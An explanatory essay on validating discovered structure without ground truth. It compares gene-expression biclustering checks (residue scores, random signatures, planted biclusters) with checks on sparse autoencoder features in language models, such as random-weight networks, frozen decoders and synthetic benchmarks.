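# Validating discovered structure without ground truth: what gene-expression biclustering can teach neural network interpretability

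## Gene modules and neural network features: what is being discovered

Biclustering is a family of methods for finding groups of genes that act together under some of the conditions measured. Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained networks work inside, and much of this work involves searching a network's internal signals for parts or directions that a person could name. Researchers in both fields look for structure in very large tables of numbers, and both lack a ground truth, an independent record of the real structure to check their discoveries against. Gene-expression researchers have developed substitute checks over more than two decades. Whether these checks are useful for networks depends first on how similar the two kinds of discovery are.

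### Modules and biclusters

A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into messenger RNA, and laboratories can measure the amount of that RNA for thousands of genes at once. The results usually go into a matrix. *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques* (Padilha and Campello, 2017) describes this matrix as having a row for each gene, a column for each experimental condition and an expression level in each entry. A condition may be a tissue sample, healthy or cancerous, or one moment in a biological process.

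Genes that share a regulator, or that do parts of one job, often rise and fall together across samples. A set of genes that does so is a co-expression module. Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, build modules from the correlations between pairs of genes and summarise each one by its eigengene, the first principal component of its members' profiles. (They use the word "module" more loosely, for any subset of genes in such a network.)

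Ordinary clustering compares genes over all conditions and puts each gene in exactly one cluster. There is little biological reason for either restriction, since a gene may take part in several pathways, and a pathway may be active only in certain tissues or at certain times. Including conditions in which the genes are unrelated makes it harder to detect their agreement in the others. Cheng and Church (2000), in *Biclustering of Expression Data*, therefore proposed grouping genes and conditions together. A bicluster is a subset of genes and the subset of conditions in which those genes behave alike, and biclusters may overlap. In human lymphoma data with 4,026 genes and 96 conditions, one of their biclusters contained 18 genes and only 11 conditions, mostly samples of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Expression of two of its genes, FMR2 and an interferon receptor chain, fell in those samples,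 contrary to their usual pattern.

"Behave alike" needs a definition, and Cheng and Church supplied one. Take a block of the matrix with gene set I and condition set J. Write aᵢⱼ for the entry of gene i under condition j, rᵢ for the mean of row i within the block, cⱼ for the mean of column j within the block, and m for the mean of the whole block. The residue of an entry is

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ − cⱼ + m

and the mean squared residue, H, is the average of the squared residues over all |I| × |J| entries. A residue is the part of an entry that the gene's own average level and the condition's general effect leave unexplained. If every gene moves up and down by the same amounts from its own starting level, nothing is left over. Here is such a block:

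| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Gene B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Gene C | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Column mean | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The residue of gene A under condition 1 is 1 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 0, and the other eight residues are also 0, so H = 0. If the middle entry changes from 4 to 13, the mean of row B becomes 8, the mean of column 2 becomes 7 and the overall mean becomes 6. The changed entry then has a residue of 13 − 8 − 7 + 6 = 4. The four entries that share its row or column each have a residue of −2, and the four corners each have a residue of 1. The squares sum to 16 + 16 + 4 = 36, so H = 36/9 = 4.

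(Cheng and Church's prose describes the score as a sum of three variances, which would give the perfect block above a score of about 14.7. Their equation is the one to use: it amounts to the block's total variance minus the variance of its row means and the variance of its column means.)

A low score alone proves little, because any single cell has H = 0, and so does any block of identical values. Cheng and Church therefore looked for large blocks with H below a threshold, and used the variance along the rows to tell blocks whose values change from flat ones. The first bicluster their program found in yeast was flat. Pontes, Giráldez and Aguilar-Ruiz (2015) point out in *Biclustering on expression data* that the score detects shifting patterns, in which genes differ by an added constant, but misses scaling patterns, in which one gene's values are a multiple of another's. For example, the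 rows (1, 2, 4), (2, 4, 8) and (3, 6, 12) are proportional, but their H is about 1.04 rather than 0. Taking logarithms first, as Cheng and Church did, turns multiples into added constants, but it does not help with a gene whose logged values vary twice as widely as another's.

### Why different programs return different groups

Cheng and Church's yeast matrix had 2,884 genes and 17 conditions, which is small by present standards, but it contains about 10⁸⁷³ possible blocks, too many to score them all. A shortcut is also unlikely, because Cheng and Church proved that finding the largest square bicluster with a score under a given threshold is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has one. Their proof turns a known hard problem into a biclustering problem. The known problem is to take two sets of points, with links between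 some of them, and find the largest equal-sized groups in which every point on one side links to every point on the other. The proof builds a matrix with 0 wherever a link exists and widely spaced numbers elsewhere, so that a large square block with a very low score corresponds to such a pair of groups.

Biclustering programs therefore take shortcuts. Cheng and Church's algorithm starts with the whole matrix, computes the average squared residue of each row and column, deletes the row or column with the highest average, and repeats until H falls below the threshold. On large matrices, it begins by deleting many rows at a time. Once H is below the threshold, it adds back any rows and columns that do not raise H, including genes whose expression follows the inverted pattern. To find a second bicluster, it overwrites the first with random numbers and starts again, so later biclusters depend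 on earlier ones.

The altered block above shows that an arbitrary choice may decide the outcome. Row B and column 2 tie for the highest average squared residue in the block, at 8. Deleting gene B leaves a perfect bicluster of two genes and three conditions, while deleting condition 2 leaves one of three genes and two conditions. Both have six entries and a score of zero, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

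Programs also give different results because they search for different patterns. Padilha and Campello compared 17 of them. One searches for genes whose values follow the same order across conditions, another reduces the data to ones and zeros and searches for blocks of ones, and several fit a statistical model of how biclusters add up to the observed matrix. Some start from randomly chosen genes. Padilha and Campello found that each program did well on only some of their tasks, and concluded that the choice of program should depend on the kind of pattern one wants. That is sensible advice for someone who knows the pattern in advance, but a researcher exploring new data often does not, and two programs may then return different lists, each correct by that program's definition.

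The right level of detail is also an open question. Cheng and Church set their yeast threshold at 300, near the low end of the scores (261 to 996) of 30 clusters that earlier researchers had published for the same data. At that setting, one published cluster reappeared as twelve biclusters, all variations on a common rhythm of activity. One had a clear double peak and contained several DNA replication genes, while another had double peaks that were barely visible. Cheng and Church interpreted the twelve biclusters as finer structure, but they could also be one group divided too finely, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer of them.

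### The Gene Ontology

Biologists can compare their gene groups with a source outside the expression matrix, the Gene Ontology (GO), which is a public catalogue of what genes do. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: molecular functions (what a gene's product does, such as binding DNA), cellular components (where the product acts) and biological processes (the larger programme it contributes to, such as DNA replication). The catalogue has 39,906 entries, called terms, linked so that narrow terms fall under broader ones. An annotation ties one gene product to one term and records the evidence. Over 1.1 million annotations are based on experiments, drawn from more than 185,000 publications. GO is the standard resource for enrichment tests, which compare a group's share of genes from a known category with the share expected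 by chance. It is not a ground truth for biclusters, because it doesn't record which genes should vary together in a particular set of samples. It is also incomplete, since only 47 per cent of human protein-coding genes have reviewed annotations in all three parts. Its terms change too, and over three years the curators added 768 and removed 4,173.

### Activations, latents and features

A neural network also yields a matrix. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Each number is an activation, the output of one unit on one input, which here is a token. The lists for many tokens form a matrix of inputs by units, in which units correspond to genes and inputs to conditions.

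Many researchers do not search this table directly, because they suspect that a network represents more properties than it has units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, state this suspicion, known as the superposition hypothesis, as an equation. The activation vector x for one input is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which each fⱼ is a direction standing for one property, m is much larger than the number of units, and nearly all the coefficients aⱼ are zero on any given input.

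A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover such a sum from the activations alone. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E and offset b turn the activation vector x into a longer list z, with ReLU replacing negative numbers by zero. The decoder matrix D and offset c then rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original. Training lowers the average over inputs of

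‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of the entries of z, and λ sets the price of using them. Raise λ, and fewer entries are active but the copy is worse. Some newer versions drop the penalty and fix the number of active entries outright. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, with 32 times as many entries in z as the layer has units: 73,728 in all.

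A latent is one entry of z together with the direction it writes to, which is the matching column dⱼ of D. A feature is a property that the studied network is thought to represent, with its own direction fⱼ. The method relies on the hope that the dⱼ line up with the fⱼ, but the loss does not guarantee this. It contains only the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, with no term for the features, because nobody knows them. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or a regularity in the training text that the network does not use. The learned latents also depend on the random seed that sets the starting point of training.

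A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activation, often by setting it to zero, to see how the output changes.

### In what sense a latent is like a bicluster

A latent is active on only some inputs and has a direction across the units. These correspond to the two parts of a bicluster, a set of columns and a pattern over the rows. The likeness is closest for biclustering methods that factorise the expression matrix. *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets* gives their common form as Y = XBᵀ + ε, where Y is the expression matrix, X holds the weight of each sample in each bicluster, B holds the weight of each gene, and ε is noise. If the rows of X are an SAE's z vectors and D replaces B, then XBᵀ is the SAE's reconstruction of the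 activation matrix, apart from the offset c.

The two problems share more than notation. In *Rectified Factor Networks*, Clevert, Mayr and colleagues (2015) tested one method both for pretraining deep networks on image data and for analyzing gene expression from two drug discovery studies. In the gene expression data, it found small and rare gene modules that other unsupervised methods had missed.

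An SAE latent differs from a bicluster in one important way, because the SAE's penalty makes only the input side sparse. *Rectified factor networks for biclustering of omics data* explains that FABIA, a well-known biclustering method, represents each bicluster by two sparse vectors, one for samples and one for genes. A latent's direction usually has some weight on every unit, so there is no short list of member units to correspond to the short list of member genes. Researchers instead inspect and name the list of inputs, which depends on a cut-off because activation is a matter of degree. A latent also contributes a strength multiplied by a direction, so its pattern is of the scaling kind, which Cheng and Church's score does not detect. An SAE latent is therefore closer to what factorisation methods find than to the original bicluster.

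### The dispute over the unit

Genes are biological units, but researchers still disagree about what to count as a unit in a neural network. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron, a single hidden unit in one of the MLP blocks that process each token separately, is the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. This argument was a major reason researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

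In the autumn of 2026 several researchers reopened the question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing comes from one idea growing into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two half-neurons, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the half-neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

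*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks incoherent if judged only by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron that does unrelated things on different occasions.

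In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sort each neuron's strong activations into modes according to the circuits it is working in at the time. They find that most neurons have a single mode or one that dominates. A neuron with several modes looks much like a gene that takes part in several pathways, and would call for the same remedy of grouping it with the inputs on which it plays a given role.

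It is less clear how much a neuron-level description would shorten the work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs do. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. A neuron-level description of a large model may therefore be long, though its individual items could still be readable. Using neurons would not remove the need for validation either, because the claim that a neuron detects travel by sea needs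 checking as much as the same claim about a latent.

### Correspondences and differences

| Gene expression | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Unit, such as a neuron | Researchers dispute the right unit |
| Condition or sample | Input, such as a token in its context | Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples |
| Expression level | Activation | Activations can be negative |
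| Bicluster | Latent with the inputs that activate it | The latent's direction usually involves every unit |
| Shared regulation or function behind a group | Feature | Neither is visible in the matrix |
| Pathway | Circuit | A circuit is relative to a chosen behaviour |
| Gene Ontology | Labelled concepts and written descriptions | Networks have no shared catalogue of comparable standing |
| Gene knockout | Ablation | Ablation is exact and reversible |

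Three differences between genes and SAE latents affect almost every check. The first is that genes keep their names from one laboratory to the next. Langfelder and colleagues could take the genes that GO lists under cholesterol synthesis, find 24 of the 28 in their mouse data, and compare the same 24 in liver, fat, muscle and brain. Latent numbers don't carry over between SAEs, so researchers must first match the latents of one SAE to those of another. They commonly use cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues use it in tests on artificial data to score each known feature by its most similar latent. Any reported agreement between two SAEs therefore depends on the choice of measure and cut-off.

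Gene-expression studies have far fewer samples than interpretability studies have inputs. Padilha and Campello's collection includes 17 yeast datasets, each with roughly a thousand genes and between 7 and 24 conditions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. With only 7 conditions, many genes will have similar expression patterns by chance. Chance matters much less with 500 million tokens, but they all pass through one trained network, so adding more doesn't show whether a second network would contain the same structure.

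Finally, a researcher can change one activation in a network and rerun it on the same input, with everything else held fixed, as many times as needed. A biologist who disables a gene must grow and measure new cells, which may adjust to the loss. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in a network, and also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to see whether the outputs kept their meaning there.

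## Setting a baseline: random groups, shuffled data and planted structure

A score for a gene group or a latent means little without a baseline. Before relying on a check, researchers need to know what score it gives when there is nothing to find, and whether the score changes when there is something. They get the baseline score from a null model, which specifies what the data or the groups would look like if there were nothing to find. They test whether the score changes by using planted structure, which is known groups or features they put into artificial data.

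### Three null models

The calculation is the same for any null. The researcher scores the real group, generates n cases from the null and scores those too. If r of them do at least as well as the real group, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

The added ones count the real group as one more draw, so p is never zero. With 1,000 draws the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001, and with 50 it is about 0.02.

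The simplest null leaves the data unchanged and draws random groups of the same size as the real one. Another permutes each gene's values across the samples, separately for every gene, which preserves each gene's values but breaks its correlations with other genes. A stricter null uses matched random groups, whose genes resemble the real members in some property that could explain the score, such as average expression.

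| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of equal size | The data, with every correlation between genes, and the group's size | The choice of members |
| Shuffled data | Each gene's own set of values | All correlation between genes, whatever its cause |
| Matched random groups | The data, the group's size and a chosen property of its members | Anything the members share beyond that property |

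The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that cell growth rate affects half of the genes in a large dataset, that each of these genes has a correlation of 0.8 with growth, and that the genes are otherwise independent. Two growth-related genes then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Suppose also that a program returns a group of 50 genes with an average pairwise correlation of 0.64. This is far above the average in shuffled data, which would be about 0. It is also far above the average in random groups, which would be about 0.16 because only a quarter of random pairs consist of two growth-related genes. But random groups matched for correlation with growth also average 0.64, so the group shows no sign of anything except growth. Its genes do vary together, but a claim that they form a new pathway would need other evidence.

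A search program picks the best-scoring group out of a huge number, so even in pure noise that group will beat random groups, matched or not, on the same score. For the score the program optimised, the fair comparison is with the best groups it finds when the whole program is run again on shuffled data.

### Random gene signatures in breast cancer

Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in cells or animals and derive a signature from it, a set of genes whose expression changes with the mechanism. They then show that the signature predicts patient survival and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 Netherlands Cancer Institute patients. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of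 its genes' expression, split the patients at the median, and compared the survival of the two halves.

Three signatures with no evident link to cancer all predicted survival significantly. They captured the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the place on the body from which skin cells came, and the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 67 per cent of 1,890 signatures from a public database covering all of biomedicine also predicted survival, as did 77 per cent of random sets of genes of the same sizes.

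Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. By the conventional test, 42 of the 47 predicted survival. But 28 of the 47 (60 per cent) were not significantly better than random signatures, and 11 (23 per cent) did worse than the median random one. Larger random signatures passed the conventional test more often. More than 90 per cent of those with over 100 genes were significant predictors, and for each of the two largest published signatures, of 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random signatures of the same size were. Even single genes had a 26 per cent chance of passing.

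The conventional p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that expression is unrelated to survival, much as it would be if the patients were shuffled. That hypothesis is false for a large part of the genome, so a signature can be statistically significant without being special.

The main reason is a confounder, an outside variable that makes unrelated things vary together. The confounder here is proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. To measure it, Venet and colleagues started from PCNA, a gene whose protein helps copy DNA and which laboratories commonly use as a marker of dividing cells. They found the 1 per cent of genes (131) whose expression tracked PCNA's most closely across 36 normal tissues, and used the median expression of these genes as an index. In the breast tumours, 58 per cent of all measured genes correlated significantly with the index. A random set of 100 genes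 would therefore contain about 58 genes that correlate with it. The set's first principal component is likely to pick up what those genes share, which probably explains why large random signatures do so well.

The strength of a published signature also depended closely on the index. Venet and colleagues measured strength by the hazard ratio, the death rate in one half of the patients divided by the rate in the other. Correlation with the index accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in hazard ratios between signatures. They then used linear regression to remove the part of each gene's expression that the index predicted. Most signatures lost nearly all of their predictive power, although a few remained strong. To check whether the adjustment had weakened predictions simply by damaging the data, they repeated it with the index values shuffled among patients, and the signatures predicted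 survival as well as they had without adjustment.

Other researchers had tried a simpler remedy, removing known cell-division genes from their signatures. This does not work, because proliferation also affects the expression of many other genes. A stem-cell signature without its cell-division genes still correlated with the proliferation index much more strongly than genes in general did.

The result held in a second group of patients and for relapse as well as death, with 29 to 40 per cent of the signatures outperforming 95 per cent of their random counterparts. Venet and colleagues caution that they did not show that proliferation drives breast cancer, and that a signature may be useful in the clinic whatever the reason it works. But we cannot infer that a mechanism matters because its signature predicts survival, unless the signature also outperforms random ones.

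### Networks with shuffled or random weights

In a neural network there is more to randomise, since a researcher can scramble the weights, the inputs or the tool that extracts the features. An early example concerned groups of neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a set of points joined by links, with one point per neuron and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of the link. They divided the points into 12 clusters and scored the division by

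n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all links of each neuron in it. A cluster with a volume of 10 and outgoing links of 2 contributes 0.2. Low totals mean well-separated clusters.

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with copies in which they had shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The shuffled copies are the harder test because training may leave a few large weights among many small ones, and such an uneven set is easier to divide into clusters however it is arranged. In small fully connected networks, penalties on large weights lowered the n-cut but made the networks less clusterable relative to their own shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies. Results for smaller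 networks varied with the training method, and on one common image dataset, most methods produced networks no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The measure uses only the weights, so it doesn't show what the clusters do.

SAEs need a different null, because researchers judge them mostly by how meaningful their latents look. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. A second version did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. The third was the model before training. They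 also included a control that should fail, in which they kept the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that no token had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents and then used each description to judge which tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where randomised networks scored lower. (Earlier work on networks with a single layer had also found that such scores separate trained from random.)

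A likely explanation is that text is already structured and random weights preserve much of that structure. If the word "small" always enters the network as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. One latent from a randomised network fired on "small", and another on "tasks". A description of such a latent can be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In experiments on toy data, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure in their inputs and some evidence that they add to it, but did not establish which effect is larger.

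Heap and colleagues did separate trained from randomised networks with a different measure, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks it rose in later layers, while in randomised ones the latents stayed tied to one token or a few. Entropy alone would not be a good test, since it was also high in the noise control. But trained networks had latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, and these are better candidates for something learned. The average interpretability score doesn't reveal them because it pools them with the single-token latents.

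### Partly frozen autoencoders

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and fixed part of the SAE at or near random values. Their Frozen Decoder keeps its random output directions fixed, so only the encoder learns. Their Frozen Encoder keeps its random input weights fixed and learns only its activation thresholds and its decoder. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each output direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

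The baselines' headline scores are close to those of fully trained SAEs. On automated interpretation, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. On probing, which here means predicting a labelled concept from a single latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, which means changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

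But no single baseline achieved all of this. The following scores are for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
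| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

All three baselines still learn something, so one could object that they are not pure nulls. The objection is strongest against the Soft-Frozen Decoder. A limit of 0.8 sounds tight, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Let w₀ be the random starting direction and f any feature direction at right angles to it. Then

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6f

has length 1 and respects the limit, yet its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly. That is right, but a partial match is within easy reach.

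The paper's further tests suggest that this freedom matters for causal editing. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the score from 0.728 to 0.681, and freezing the decoder completely lowered it to about 0.55. The score averages success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder therefore does only slightly better than an edit with no effect, and the SAE in the headline near tie was free to learn a good deal. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so their agreement there shows very little.

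The interpretability result has a similar weakness. The Soft-Frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88, but with a Frozen Encoder only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

The probing result is more robust. The Frozen Decoder, whose directions are random and never trained, scored within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues helped it somewhat by drawing those directions to match the overall covariance of the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the score was 0.669, still most of the way from guessing to full training. The baseline's encoder does learn, but a null only has to lack the property that the score is supposed to demonstrate, which here is a learned set of directions. A completely random SAE would involve no learning, but it would be much easier to beat. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that so little learning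 is enough because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

"Match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three training seeds each, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds are too few to show that the scores were equal in the remaining comparisons. The results suggest that training usually improves these scores, but that a large part of a score such as 0.72 can be reached without learned directions. The margin over a frozen baseline is therefore much better evidence than the score itself, and each of the three baselines needs its own comparison because each removes something different.

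### Planted biclusters

None of these nulls can show whether a method would find a real group if there were one. To test that, researchers need data containing a group they already know about. Padilha and Campello built matrices of random numbers with 500 genes and 200 conditions and planted a bicluster of 50 genes and 50 conditions in each. They made 20 matrices for each of six patterns: a constant block, an "upregulated" block with values far above the background, a shifting pattern, a scaling pattern, a combination of shifting and scaling, and a "plaid" pattern that generalises the shifting one.

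They ran 15 of their 17 programs on these matrices and tested the other two separately, because those two divide the whole matrix into a checkerboard. Twelve of the 15 recovered one pattern, two recovered two, and one recovered four. The program that recovered four looks for high correlation between genes, and adding a constant to a gene's values or multiplying them by a constant does not change that correlation. The programs mostly found the kind of structure they assume. None recovered the plaid pattern, not even the two whose statistical models allow for it.

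Cheng and Church's program recovered only the constant block. Its score, H, is also zero for a perfect upregulated block and for a perfect shifting pattern, so the failure must come from the search rather than the score's definition. Padilha and Campello explain that the program misses upregulated blocks because rows and columns with unusually high values have the largest residues while it is still working on the whole matrix, so it deletes them early. Planted data can expose this kind of fault, which inspecting the finished biclusters would not reveal.

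Six of the programs kept agreement scores above 0.9 when Padilha and Campello added noise as large as the background variation, but two others found the planted block only when there was no noise. Most programs did badly when two biclusters shared rows and columns. Cheng and Church's did so partly because it overwrites one bicluster with random numbers, which damages any other that overlaps it.

In these tests, the programs had some help that a researcher with real data would not have. Programs that needed the number of biclusters received the true number, two of them also received the true size, and Padilha and Campello chose settings by their performance on the hardest planted data. The choice of planted pattern can also favour particular programs. Padilha and Campello left out a widely used older collection partly because its biclusters were of a type that only a few of the programs look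 for.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on SAEs. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, the same 32 to 1 ratio as in their SAEs for real models. Each artificial activation vector was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the number of planted directions and the approximate number used in each vector.

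In the more realistic version, some features appeared far more often than others. The four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the planted features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The frequencies largely explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much of the data while recovering so few of the features. The most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features produce nearly 60 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent produce almost 99 per cent. Representing the common features therefore lowers the training loss much more than representing the rest. Whether 43 per cent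 is a poor result depends on how much the rare features matter to the researcher.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the four designs still failed when Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With so many feature directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of the wrong directions can approximate an activation vector well.

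TopK differs only slightly from BatchTopK. It keeps the 20 strongest latents for every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to a real language model, where partly frozen versions came roughly as close to full training for TopK as for the other designs. A near-perfect result on planted features may therefore depend on details of the artificial data.

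Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make the artificial data more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Others tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real language model always has more features than an SAE has latents.

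No SAE design recovered the features fully. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector of its closest feature and calculated its F1, which combines how often the detector is right when it fires with how many of the feature's appearances it catches. A perfect detector scores 1, and the best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers given the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was easy to read from the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failures of SAEs on real models are not all due to features that aren't straight directions, because SAEs also fail here, where every feature is a straight direction by construction. They accept that an SAE with too few latents has an incentive to blend features, and regard this as the problem that better designs should solve.

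Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit, the design with the highest explained variance, did badly at recovering features. It picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its match with the planted features got worse.

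SAE designs rank differently across these experiments. Matryoshka was the best design for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, it came last of four. The two groups used different training settings and different rules for matching latents to features. Suppose one latent has a similarity of 0.7 to each of two features, and no other latent resembles either. Korznikov and colleagues matched each feature to its most similar latent, which gives an average of 0.7. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed each latent to match only one feature, which gives about 0.35. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such experiments show recovery only for data generated in the chosen way, and that the percentage depends on the matching rule.

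Failure on planted features is therefore more informative than success. An SAE that cannot recover features from data built entirely from linear directions is unlikely to do better on a language model. But success may not carry over, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may contain phenomena no one has thought to simulate.

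### Checking the checks

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether the scores they use on real models track the truth. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, ranked them by how well they matched the planted features, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three standard scores. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

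Probing did reasonably well, with correlations of up to 0.87, but its scores can hit a ceiling. When the probe could use 16 latents to detect a single planted feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with similarly high probing scores may therefore differ greatly in quality.

The other two scores measure how removing latents affects separate classifiers. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing latents damages the classifier for one concept more than those for related concepts. At its usual setting, its correlation with true SAE quality was −0.03. As a negative control, Chanin also ran it on planted features that were too rare for the SAEs to represent. A sound score should show no relation to quality there, but the correlation was 0.42. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well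 removing latents corrects a biased classifier. A perfect SAE, which Chanin built directly from the planted features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 latents were removed instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score lower. On a real language model, both scores fell during training with 500 latents removed, so an SAE that had barely begun to learn would score higher than one trained for longer.

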